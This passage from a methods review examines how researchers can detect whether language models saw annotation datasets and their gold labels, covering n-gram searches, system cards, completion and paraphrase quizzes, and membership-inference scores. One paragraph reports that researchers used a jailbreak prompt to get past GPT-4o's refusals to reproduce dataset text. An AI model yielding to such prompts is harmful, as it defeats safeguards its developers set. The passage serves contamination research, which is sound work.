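The expected agreement is hard to estimate. With only two categories, every mistake the model makes on these texts matches the wrong gold label. With more categories, people and models still tend to make the same mistakes, as the Austrian party-name experiment showed. A researcher could estimate the expected agreement from how often the model makes the same confusion on newly coded texts, or from how often an additional coder gives the published wrong label. The formula also assumes that the model recalls wrong labels as readily as correct ones, which may not be true if the text clearly points to another category. Small samples also make the result imprecise. With 100 texts, the standard error is about 4 points, roughly the increase that 5% recall would produce.

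Direct measurements of this kind are scarce. The closest is in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), on choosing the dictionary sense in which a sentence uses a word. This is a real annotation task with public gold labels, many of them open to dispute. One set of new labels in the study differs from those in SemCor, a standard corpus for the task, in 21% of cases. The study examined whether models were repeating published labels and concluded that their agreement reflected competence similar to that of lexicographers. It calls this evidence, not proof, and notes that the result limits how far the models could have memorised the published labels, but not how far they had memorised the correct usage.

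## What developers disclose, and what searchable training corpora can show

Developers can search their own training data for a dataset, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. But they mostly search for the benchmarks on which they report scores, and they usually search for copied text, a method that can easily miss a gold label.

### How developers look for overlap

The most common check looks for a long run of words or characters that appears in both a test item and a training document. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI used runs of 8 to 13 words, depending on the benchmark. For GPT-4, in 2023, it removed spaces and symbols, took three random 50-character stretches from each test item, and counted the item as contaminated if any of them appeared in the training data. A developer can check before training and delete the matching documents (decontamination), or check afterwards and report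 scores separately for the items without a match.

In this invented example, a coder has filed a manifesto sentence under 504 (welfare state expansion): "We will raise child benefit by ten pounds a week for every family on a low income." The sentence has 17 words, so it contains five overlapping runs of 13 words. The table shows the result of a 13-word search on five possible training documents.

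| Training document | Longest shared run | Match? | Contains the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme on the party's website | 17 words | Yes | No |
| A copy of the dataset, with 504 beside the sentence | 17 words | Yes | Yes |
| The same copy, but with "twelve pounds" | 10 words | No | Yes |
| "Every family on a low income will get ten pounds a week more in child benefit", with 504 | 6 words | No | Yes |
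| A file of sentence numbers and codes, without the sentences | 0 words | No | Yes |

The search gives the same result for the party's website and the exact copy of the dataset, although only the copy contains the answer. It misses the other three documents. All five runs include the fifth to thirteenth words, so changing any one of those nine words hides the sentence from the search. The 50-character method misses the same documents, because the edited copy shares at most 37 consecutive characters with the original and the reworded one at most 23.

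The file of bare codes is a realistic case. Twitter datasets, for instance, have often included only tweet IDs and labels because of the platform's terms. Searching for a label alone doesn't work, since "504" appears on countless unrelated pages. OpenAI's check for GPT-4 compared only the question or passage and ignored the answers. This kind of search measures text contamination, so a clean result does not rule out label contamination.

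Short texts are also hard to check. "We will cut taxes" is too short to produce a 13-word match, and a search for the whole sentence would match any page that happens to contain it.

A canary string, like the one in BIG-bench, also works for a reworded copy or a file of bare codes, if the file includes the string. A team publishing gold labels could therefore repeat the string in every row, so that it survives if someone copies only part of the table.

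### What system cards and legal summaries contain

Developers publish a "system card" with each major model, describing its testing and, briefly, its training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the data in one sentence, stating that OpenAI used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic removes duplicates, which should reduce how often a model sees the same labelled file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the training section for the 5.2 models, released in November, does not differ meaningfully from earlier ones.

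Some cards discuss contamination. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, has a section on it that covers the SWE-bench programming tests, CharXiv Reasoning (questions about scientific charts) and MMMU-Pro (university-level questions with images). The September card has no such section, although it lists the websites that Anthropic blocked during Humanity's Last Exam. None of these tests is the kind of annotation dataset social scientists use. Anthropic doesn't report scores on such datasets, so a researcher can infer almost nothing from a card that doesn't mention their dataset.

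The European Union's AI Act now requires somewhat more disclosure. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content on an official form, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. This duty has applied since August 2025. The form is meant to provide a "common minimal baseline" of information, according to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The FAQ gives copyright holders as an example of who might need this information.

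A researcher looking for a particular dataset probably won't find it named. The form calls for the names of "large" public datasets, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only Common Crawl. OpenAI describes the others as datasets that third parties have made available through public repositories, online platforms and specialised websites. These could include a labelled dataset on Hugging Face, but readers cannot tell. OpenAI also lists the types of domain it crawled, such as research repositories and document-sharing services, but does not name any sites.

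Such a summary is unlikely ever to list an annotation dataset, because these datasets are so small relative to the training data. The Manifesto Project had coded 620,000 quasi-sentences by 2016, which is about 12 million tokens at 20 tokens per quasi-sentence. GPT-6 Astra's text data exceed 10 trillion tokens, so all of the project's quasi-sentences would make up about a millionth of the total.

The summary does help with narrower questions. OpenAI did not design its crawler to get past passwords, and Anthropic also rules out password-protected pages, so neither crawler should have collected labels from behind the Manifesto Project's registration wall, though either could have found a copy elsewhere. Depending on users' settings, OpenAI may also train on conversations in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, so researchers could have supplied labels in their own queries. OpenAI also used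 GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write training data, which could pass on labels that those models had memorised. Some training data may date from as late as 6 August 2026, although OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation page gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April.

Under California's AB 2013, which passed in 2024 and applies from January 2026, developers must provide a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including the sources or owners. They can probably do this without naming a small research dataset.

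### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of a developer abandoning an exposed test involves SWE-bench Verified, a programming test made up of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model sees the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after engineers had screened out faulty problems. It stopped reporting scores in February 2026 and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

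OpenAI reviewed 138 of the remaining problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function by a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct fix would usually fail.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the bug report did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the parameter's name and the approximate version of the software that introduced it. Passing such a test is much like agreeing with a wrong gold label. However, the knowledge seems to have come from the software's release notes, so deleting every copy of the benchmark from the training data might not have removed it.

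OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the bug report for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases and reviewed the published examples by hand.

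This is convincing evidence of exposure, but OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 problems each model could recall. It also published only evidence from the models' behaviour, even for GPT-5.2, whose training data it could have searched.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, estimated the effect of contamination on scores by removing problems whose fixes were probably in each model's training data. Among the ten best leaderboard entries, success rates on medium-difficulty problems fell by more than 20% relative to the original rates. The drop shrank from 40% for 2023 entries to 5% for 2025 entries, which they attribute to newer models generalising better.

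That trend seems to conflict with OpenAI's view that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure. Both could be right if newer models solve most of the sound problems by skill, and further gains must come from the faulty ones, where recall helps most. For annotation, this would mean that exposure matters most when agreement with the gold labels is already high and the remaining disagreements include many errors in those labels.

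Moving to a less exposed dataset doesn't help much if its gold standard is poor. OpenAI at first recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

### Searching open corpora

Researchers can't search the training data of GPT-6 Astra, but they can search Common Crawl, which OpenAI names as one of its sources. Di Leo and colleagues searched it for their party-position benchmark. Common Crawl's index lists the web addresses in each crawl, so the easiest check is to look up every page known to host the dataset. Infini-gram, a search engine released in 2024, counts how often an exact string appears in open corpora such as Dolma, and its successor, Infini-gram mini, does the same for large parts of Common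 Crawl. OLMoTrace matches the output of the open-data OLMo models to passages in their training data.

It makes sense to search for the texts, the labels and the codebook separately:

- **Texts.** Draw a random set of validation texts and a random set from the target corpus, and search for a distinctive run of eight or more words from each. A large difference between the two shares, such as 70% and 20%, makes the validation sample a poor guide to the target corpus.
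- **Labels.** Search for a piece of the data file as it would look in raw form, such as the last words of a sentence, then the comma or tab, then the code. Since formats vary, it is also worth reading what surrounds each text match. Column names and row numbers can turn up a file of bare codes.
- **Codebook.** Search for an unusual sentence from the rules. The category titles are too generic.

Finding material in a searchable corpus shows that it was available to anyone who trained on that corpus, but the developer of a closed model may have filtered it out, and the model may have retained none of it. Failing to find the material is harder to interpret, because exact search, like the developers' own checks, misses reworded and badly converted copies. Closed models are also trained on licensed archives, users' conversations and pages that the open corpus lacks.

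How far a result should change a researcher's mind depends on how much the two collections overlap. Suppose that, before searching, the researcher gives a 30% chance that the labelled file was in a closed model's training data. If it was, there is a 60% chance that the open corpus has it too, and if it wasn't, a 10% chance. These numbers are invented, but Bayes' rule then gives

P(exposed | hit) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

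P(exposed | miss) = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.16

If the overlap were 30% instead of 60%, a hit would raise the probability only to 0.56 and a miss would lower it only to 0.25. Nobody outside the developer knows the real figures, so the calculation is mainly useful for showing that a hit tends to be more informative than a miss.

The overlap is probably high for popular code. Wu and colleagues found more than 85% of the source projects for six bug-fixing benchmarks in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. To assess a closed model, they first test whether it can complete unusual snippets from a project, as a sign that the project was in its training data. They then check the project's public history to see whether the fix was still in the code shortly before the model's cutoff. If both hold, they count the problem as contaminated.

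The method was tested on three models with known training data. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a contaminated problem above a clean one, was around 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of clean problems.

The second step also works well for annotation. If a team put its labelled file on GitHub in 2019 and never took it down, any later crawl of that repository could have collected it. If the file first appeared after the model's training ended, that copy can't be the source of a leak. The first step is harder to apply, because a repository with one data file and a short script contains few unusual snippets to test.

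### Should researchers use open models instead?

Palmer, Smith and Spirling argued in a 2024 commentary that academics who use proprietary language models should have to justify that choice explicitly. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, give similar reasons for testing only open-weight models. A company can change or withdraw a closed model without notice, so others may not be able to repeat a study, and researchers can't measure how much energy the model uses.

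These are good arguments for open weights, but they don't address contamination. McLaren and colleagues tested models such as Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and GPT OSS, whose developers have released the weights but not the full training data. Three of their four annotation tasks replicate earlier papers, and one of the four is manifesto coding. Any of the models may have been trained on some of the gold labels. Researchers can run some statistical tests on open-weight models that they can't run on closed ones, but they can search the training data only for open-data models such as OLMo.

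The usual reply is that closed models perform better and are easier to use. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest of 74 models on a general ability index, with 65 against a median of 40 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. But the index does not measure annotation, where general ability seems to be a weaker guide. McLaren and colleagues found that mid-sized models often matched or beat larger ones from the same family, and that the best model varied by task. They add that smaller classifiers fine-tuned on labelled examples still do better on many such tasks. ManifestoBERTa's narrow lead over the commercial models in Li and Fang's test is consistent with this, although the test sentences differed. Because McLaren and colleagues tested no closed models, their results don't show how large the gap with closed models is.

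Cost is rarely decisive at current prices. Suppose a researcher wants to code 100,000 sentences, and each prompt contains a 1,450-token codebook and 50 tokens of text. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, with a 98% discount on input stored from earlier requests. If the discount applies to the codebook every time, the input costs about $63. A ten-token answer to each prompt adds $40. If the model also writes 500 tokens of reasoning per sentence, the total is about $2,100. An open-weight model has no per-token charge, but somebody has to set it up and pay for the hardware. McLaren and colleagues used data-centre graphics processors.

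A researcher who prefers a closed model can also run an open-data model on the same validation sample. If a search of the open-data model's training data finds no trace of the labels, and that model scores about as well as the closed one, then a model can reach that score without recalling the labels. The closed model may still have recalled some of them. If the closed model scores much higher, the cause could be recall or better ability at the task.

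## Asking the model to reproduce or recognise the dataset

Researchers can also use membership tests to infer from a model's behaviour whether given data was in its training set. The simplest tests need only the text of the model's answers, so they can be run on closed models. A researcher can ask the model to complete an item from its opening words, pick the original item from a set of paraphrases, or give an item's label without seeing the item.

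### Completing an item from its opening words

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, draw ten items at random from a dataset and send each to the model in two prompts. The guided prompt includes the dataset's name, the part of it that the item comes from (training, validation or test), the item's opening and its label, with an instruction to complete the item exactly as it appears in the dataset. The general prompt includes the same opening and label but doesn't name the dataset or the part, and the instruction is only to write a suitable ending.

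For the invented sentence "We will raise child benefit by ten pounds a week for every family on a low income", coded 504 (welfare state expansion), the prompts might read:

> Guided: This is the beginning of a sentence in the Manifesto Corpus, from the [party] programme of [year]. Its code is 504. Finish the sentence exactly as it appears in the corpus: "We will raise child benefit by"
>
> General: Finish this sentence from a party programme so that it fits code 504, welfare state expansion: "We will raise child benefit by"

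It matters where the researcher cuts the sentence. Here the model has to supply the amount, which it is unlikely to guess. If the cut came after "every family on a", almost any model would add "low income".

There are two ways to score the completions. The first is to measure how much each one overlaps with the true ending and check whether the guided prompt does significantly better than the general one. A common measure of overlap is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The second is to have a person or another model sort the completions into exact matches, near-exact matches and the rest. Golchin and Surdeanu count that part of the dataset as contaminated if the ten completions include at least one exact match or two near-exact ones.

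| Completion | ROUGE-L | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ten pounds a week for every family on a low income | 1.00 | Exact |
| ten pounds a week for all families on low incomes | 0.67 | Near-exact |
| inflation every year and end the two-child limit | 0.11 | No match |

They applied this to the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Human judges concluded from the completions that GPT-4 had been trained on test or validation items from three of seven datasets, including AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic, and that GPT-3.5 had been trained on those from one. When GPT-4 applied the matching rule instead, its verdicts agreed with the human ones in 27 of 28 cases. But the human judges had applied the same rule to the same kind of evidence, so this mainly shows that GPT-4 can grade completions. As a better check, they trained GPT-3.5 on part of each of three datasets, and it then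 reproduced at least one item from each exactly.

A dataset's name can indicate what its items look like, so a model may score better with the guided prompt even without contamination. Golchin and Surdeanu go too far when they argue that only contamination can explain a better score, on the grounds that only the names have changed. In their example from WNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the first sentence is about a dog that chased a cat up a tree and includes the words "It waited at the top". With the guided prompt, GPT-4 correctly gave the second sentence as "The cat waited at the top." WNLI's second sentences typically replace a pronoun in this way, so a model that knew the format could have written it without having seen the pair.

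Both prompts already include the label, so a correct completion is evidence only that the model has seen the text. Golchin and Surdeanu assume that a model trained on an item was also trained on its label. That is reasonable for a dataset that circulates as one file containing both texts and labels, but not for party programmes, which are on the web without their labels.

### Picking the original from paraphrases

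A model may recognise a sentence that it can't recite. In *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023), the model therefore chooses between the original and close paraphrases:

> Which option appears word for word in the Manifesto Corpus, in the [party] programme of [year]? Answer with one letter.
>
> A) We will increase child benefit by ten pounds a week for each family on a low income. Code 504.
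>
> B) We will raise child benefit by ten pounds a week for every family on a low income. Code 504.
>
> C) We will lift child benefit by ten pounds per week for every household on a low income. Code 504.
>
> D) We will boost child benefit by ten pounds a week for all families on a modest income. Code 504.
>
> E) None of these.

Models tend to prefer certain positions whatever the options say, so the procedure has a correction for this:

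1. A language model writes four paraphrases of each of 100 items, replacing words with synonyms.
2. The tested model takes a first quiz containing only paraphrases and "none of these". The researcher notes which of the positions A to D it picks fewer than 20 times.
3. The researcher puts the originals in one of these unpopular positions and repeats the quiz, then does the same for each of the other unpopular positions.
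4. The highest share of originals picked in any position is the upper estimate of contamination. The lower estimate corrects that share for chance, in the same way as Cohen's kappa.

On the training part of AG News, GPT-4 answered the first quiz with A 29 times and "none of these" 71 times. It then picked the originals 88 times when they were in position B, 80 times in C and 75 times in D. The upper estimate is therefore 88%. The lower estimate is also 88%, because GPT-4 never picked B in the first quiz.

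For GPT-3.5 on the test part of IMDB, a set of film reviews, the published range is 46% to 55%. This implies that GPT-3.5 had picked the winning position 16% of the time when it held only paraphrases:

lower estimate = (0.55 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) = 0.46

Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets, then tested 100 of these items with both completion and the quiz. Completion identified 0% to 1% of them, while the quiz identified 70% to 87%. On items that the models had not seen, the quiz's upper estimate was 2% to 5%.

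Tests on newer models and other datasets have exposed several weaknesses in the quiz. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, gave it to seven recent models on 85 combinations of dataset and language. In one check, they used the same 100 maths problems twice and changed only the dataset's name in the prompt. The share of originals picked changed by 1 percentage point for one model and by 23 for another, which is larger than many differences a researcher might want to interpret.

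Scores also depend on the paraphrases. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that when the paraphrases were too close to the original, scores stayed near the 20% expected from guessing, whether or not the model had seen the data. Misspelt or inaccurate paraphrases raise scores, because the model can rule them out. Paraphrase quality varied with the language, so a low score on, say, Finnish manifestos might reflect Finnish paraphrases that were too close to the original. Uppadhyay and colleagues also point out that taking the best result across positions is optimistic.

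Every option carries the correct label, so the quiz doesn't test for label contamination either. Varying the label instead of the sentence would not solve this, because the quiz would then be an ordinary annotation task, which a model can pass by applying the codebook.

### Asking for the label without the text

If the prompt leaves out the sentence, the model has nothing to apply the codebook to. A researcher can identify the item by its place in the data file:

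> In the Manifesto Corpus file for the [party] programme of [year], what is the code of row 212? Answer with one three-digit code. If you are unsure, guess.

The score is the number of correct codes minus the number the model would get right from general knowledge alone. For a green party, for example, guesses of environmental codes will often be correct. The researcher can estimate this baseline by comparing each of the same answers with the code of a randomly chosen row from the same programme.

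Suppose the model gives the right code for 40 of 200 rows, and its answers match the shuffled codes 18 times on average. The difference of 22 is more than five times the standard deviation expected by chance (about 4), which is good evidence that the model has some information about specific rows. If only 24 codes were right, the difference would be 6, which could easily be chance.

Programmes have chapters, however, so a model could know that row 212 falls in the section on welfare without having memorised its code. Comparing the model's answers for row 212 with the code of a nearby row, such as 215, helps to separate the two cases. If the answers match that code as often as they match row 212's own, the model probably knows only the topic of that part of the programme.

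For this kind of test, a row number or an internal ID from the data file is a better identifier than one that has meaning elsewhere. In their study of congressional bills, Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o each bill's official number and description. Asking for the topic code from the number alone would be such a test, but a bill's number also appears in news reports and official records, so the model could remember what the bill was about and work out the code.

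Models can sometimes recall material from such an identifier. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one problem from its identification number alone. But the test is hard to pass, because the model must have memorised the link between the identifier and the label, whereas in ordinary annotation the sentence itself can prompt the memory. Magar and Schwartz's models benefited from labels that they often could not fill in when prompted. Passing this test is therefore the most direct evidence of label contamination that text output alone can give, but failing it is very weak evidence against contamination.

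### GPT-4o on bills and headlines

Ludwig and colleagues ran the largest completion test on social science data, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and reported it in December 2025. They sampled 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016 and gave the model each bill's number and the first half of its description. GPT-4o completed 344 descriptions exactly. They did the same with 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, supplying the company's name and the date, and GPT-4o completed 60 exactly.

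They then told the model to use no information from after the date of the bill or headline. It completed 330 bills and 73 headlines. Ludwig and colleagues take this as evidence that such an instruction doesn't prevent leakage. However, the description of a bill already existed when the bill was introduced, so reproducing it doesn't break the instruction. The counts also don't show whether the rise from 60 to 73 headlines is more than noise.

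Two other results from the experiment are weaker evidence of exposure than they may seem. GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House 91.2% of the time, which Ludwig and colleagues attribute to training on the text. But only 7.4% of the bills passed, so always answering "no" would have been right 92.6% of the time. They also report that the inexact completions were much closer in meaning to the original than two random bills are to each other, but any sensible continuation would be, because it stays on the bill's subject.

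The exact matches are better evidence, but some of them may be guesses. One bill that GPT-4o completed would give Medicare beneficiaries more information "to prevent health care fraud and for other purposes". The last four words are a stock phrase in bill titles, and preventing fraud is a fairly predictable aim. A model that knew about the deal could finish the headline "sinclair completes acquisition of regional sports networks from disney". Another headline ends with an analyst's new price target of 62 for a company's shares, which is much harder to guess.

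Party programmes use many similar phrases, and a sentence such as "We will cut taxes" has no distinctive ending. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions, limited its completion test to questions longer than 150 tokens, because shorter ones often open with generic instructions. Few manifesto sentences are that long. A researcher could instead use a passage of several sentences, or select sentences with a name, number or unusual wording in the second half.

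Guessable endings are a particular problem for the rule that one exact match in ten is enough to flag a dataset. At GPT-4o's exact-match rate of 3.4% on the bills, a random sample of ten would contain at least one exact match about 30% of the time. The rule would wrongly flag the dataset in those samples if all the matches were guesses, and exact matches alone would miss the exposure in the other samples if all the matches were memorised.

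### Comparing with texts the model cannot have seen

A negative control shows how many texts a model completes or recognises without exposure. Ludwig and colleagues had none, since all their bills and headlines were older than GPT-4o. They could have run the same test on bills introduced after the model's training ended. If GPT-4o had completed 150 of 10,000 new descriptions, exposure would be the obvious explanation for about 194 of the 344 matches. The new bills would also need new wording, because members of Congress often reintroduce old ones.

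*Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, November 2026) most clearly shows the value of a control. It studies models that assign probabilities to a fixed set of options. One of its datasets describes places by their coordinates, address and nearby towns. For 200 of these places, Wongso and colleagues put the published description beside three versions with slightly altered numbers, and asked which one appeared word for word in a public dataset. They then built 200 unpublished control descriptions by combining one place's coordinates and address with another place's nearby towns, and altered them in the same way.

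GPT-6 Luna favoured the unaltered version for 47.2% of the published descriptions and 47.2% of the control descriptions, where chance would give 25%. The unaltered text must have had some feature that the model favoured, such as more natural-looking numbers. Without the controls, the result would have looked like strong evidence of memorisation. Jev-1.14, another closed model, favoured the unaltered version for 38.5% of the published descriptions and 31.0% of the controls, a difference that was not statistically significant.

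GPT-6 Luna also picked the first option in 97% of queries. Wongso and colleagues dealt with this by asking each question four times, with the unaltered text in a different position each time, and averaging the probabilities. If a model returns only a letter, a researcher can rotate the options in the same way and count the choices.

For the child benefit sentence, good controls would be sentences from programmes that the same parties published after the model's training ended. The researcher should cut or paraphrase these sentences in the same way and put the same dataset name in the prompt.

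In *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues compared four text-only tests on six models released in 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests were completion, a paraphrase quiz, filling in a missing name, and a new familiarity scale. The passages came from research papers and Wikipedia articles, some from 2020, which the models had presumably seen, and some from after the models' training. None of the tests could reliably tell the two groups apart. Their AUCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.57, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

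In the familiarity scale test, the model receives a paper's title and three passages: an original, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated one. The model ranks them from 1 to 3, or scores them from 0 to 10, by how likely they are to appear in the paper. On the 0 to 10 scale, models usually gave both the original and the paraphrase 8 to 10 and the unrelated passage 0 to 3. GPT-4o put the passages in the right order for 68% of the papers it had presumably seen and 74% of those it had not. Its answers seem to reflect how well a passage fits the title, which a model can judge without having seen the paper.

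In the paraphrase quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the original for 92% of the older papers, but also for 82% of the newer ones. Janicki and colleagues attribute the high scores on unseen text to better reasoning. Using the 82% as the baseline in the kappa-style correction gives

(0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

This would mean the model recognised more than half of the older passages from memory. But with about 100 passages in each group, the data are compatible with anything from almost none to all of them. As models get better at spotting originals they have never seen, this test becomes less able to detect memory.

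The study is less conclusive about whether such tests can ever work. Nobody outside the developers knows whether the older passages were in the training data, and if they weren't, there was no exposure for the tests to detect. The Wikipedia comparison used old and new versions of the same articles, which may share much of their wording. The results do show that a high score on a single passage is not enough to conclude that the model has seen it.

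### What hits, misses and refusals show

Exact completion of a long, unpredictable passage is strong evidence that the model was trained on that text or near-copies. It doesn't show that the model was also trained on the label, or that the validation score is too high. The target corpus may be just as exposed, so the completion test is worth running on random target texts too.

If the model fails to complete any items, that is much weaker evidence. When Golchin and Surdeanu planted every tested item, completion still identified at most 1% of them, so a researcher who gets no matches in 100 attempts has learned almost nothing. The model may also have seen a paraphrase or a discussion of the dataset. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists both as kinds of contamination that can raise scores, but neither would help a model recite the original wording.

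Some models also refuse to reproduce dataset items. Golchin and Surdeanu found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 completed items on request, while the November version often declined, which they attribute to new safety mechanisms. Janicki and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini offered a summary instead of the exact text. They got completions only with a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. A quiz is less likely to trigger a refusal because the model answers with a single letter.

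A model that refuses to reproduce a dataset may still have memorised parts of it. *KMMMU* gave three leading models the first 35% of each exam question, with and without the exam's name and year. The models mostly refused to continue the question or continued it inaccurately, and adding the name and year did not clearly help. The paper takes this as a sign that contamination was not a major factor. But Gemini 3 Flash refused less often than the other two models and reproduced the questions somewhat more accurately, so the others' refusals may have hidden some memorised text.

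Researchers should count refusals separately from failed completions. If a model declines 60 of 100 items and completes 2 of the rest exactly, its completion rate is 2 in 40, or 5%. This rate applies to all 100 items only if the model declines memorised and unmemorised items equally often. A filter designed to stop the model from copying protected text would probably block memorised items more often, so the true rate would be higher.

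## Statistical tests of exposure and how little they can detect

Completion and quiz tests detect exposure only if the model can recite an item or pick it out from alternatives. Statistical membership tests rely on a weaker signal, which is that a model should assign slightly higher probabilities to text it was trained on than to similar text it was not trained on. The difference is so small that a test on one text does little better than guessing, and closed services mostly withhold the probabilities needed to measure it.

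### Scores from token probabilities

A language model gives every token in a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. The simplest test score is the loss, which is the average of −log(probability) over all the tokens. The test classifies a text as "seen" in training if its loss is below a threshold. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K%, a score that averages over only the least probable k% of tokens, because an unseen text is more likely to contain a few words that the model gave very low probabilities.

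In an invented example, the sentence "We will raise child benefit by ten pounds a week" has ten tokens, one per word. A model that has not seen the sentence assigns a probability of 0.01 to both "child" and "ten", and 0.5 to every other word. Training on the sentence raises the probability of "child" and "ten" to 0.05 each.

| | Loss | Min-20% |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence not in training data | 1.48 | 4.61 |
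| Sentence in training data | 1.15 | 3.00 |

Training on a sentence lowers both scores, but "We will cut taxes" would score low on both even if the model had never seen it. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to mistake unseen text made up of common words for training text. Other scores are meant to adjust for how predictable a text is. Some divide the loss by the text's compressed size, some subtract the loss under a second model, and others compare the text with slightly altered versions of itself.

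### Why a single text gives almost no signal

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five of these scores on Pythia, a family of open-data models with up to 12 billion parameters. The seen texts came from the training part of Pythia's corpus, the Pile, and the unseen texts from its test part, so the two groups should have differed only in exposure. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.50. For the largest model, the AUC was 0.51 for loss, 0.52 for Min-K% and 0.56 for the comparison with a second model. No score had an AUC above 0.6 on any type of text except computer code.

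Duan and colleagues give two main reasons why these tests detect so little. First, developers train on an enormous amount of text and use most of it about once, which leaves little trace of any one document. The scores worked better on models that had gone through the same data several times. Second, "unseen" text is rarely all new. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data. Party programmes, with their stock phrases, probably overlap at least as much.

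Small edits also make these tests fail. After Duan and colleagues changed a few tokens in texts that the models had seen, the tests classified the edited texts as unseen, often more confidently than texts the models had not seen. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% had an average AUC across five models of 0.56 to 0.62 on the original texts, depending on text length, and 0.53 to 0.58 on paraphrased texts.

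Better scores might help, but probably not much. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) scaled up one of the strongest known tests, which requires training many comparison models on similar data. The test beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, and a researcher studying a closed model couldn't run it.

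Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers and identified eight assumptions behind the detection methods. They conclude that six can fail:

- a seen text has a higher probability than unseen texts
- it has a higher probability than altered versions of itself
- it has a higher probability than it would under a model that has not seen it
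- the model can reproduce it
- the model's output varies less when continuing it
- the dataset's name is enough to make the model produce its items

The other two assumptions are that a model can fill in missing details of an item it has seen and that it does worse on altered versions of such items. Fu and colleagues found these assumptions hard to evaluate, so they remain unverified.

They also tested three of the assumptions. AUCs were close to 0.5 on pretraining data, but on fine-tuning data they ranged from about 0.5 on some datasets to 0.99 for one score on a medical dataset. This is mildly encouraging for annotation, because fine-tuning collections are the most direct way for labels to enter a model. But since a test can work on one fine-tuning dataset and fail on another, a negative result on a new dataset can't show that the model wasn't trained on it.

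### Tests that detected the date instead

Some earlier papers reported much better results, often because of how they chose the unseen texts. The WikiMIA benchmark, from the same paper as Min-K%, consists of Wikipedia pages about events and uses their dates to decide which ones a model has seen. A page about a recent event contains names and dates that an older model predicts poorly, so its loss is high for reasons unrelated to whether that particular page was in the training data. Duan and colleagues think this shift over time explains the earlier successes.

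In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2025), Das, Zhang and Tramèr trained classifiers on the texts alone, without using the language model. These classifiers matched or beat the membership tests. Meeus and colleagues catalogued such evaluation failures in a 2025 review, *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere (and How to Fix It)*. *Gap-K%* (2026) still used WikiMIA as one of its two benchmarks.

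Differences in subject have the same effect. Fu and colleagues got a high AUC when the seen texts came from an easily predicted field and the unseen texts from a harder one, and a low AUC when they swapped the fields, because the test was measuring how predictable each field was.

A researcher who uses new party programmes as negative controls for old ones has this problem too, because the new ones mention different politicians and crises. It is therefore worth training a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart by their wording. If it succeeds, a difference in loss between the groups is not good evidence of exposure.

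### Testing for the published order

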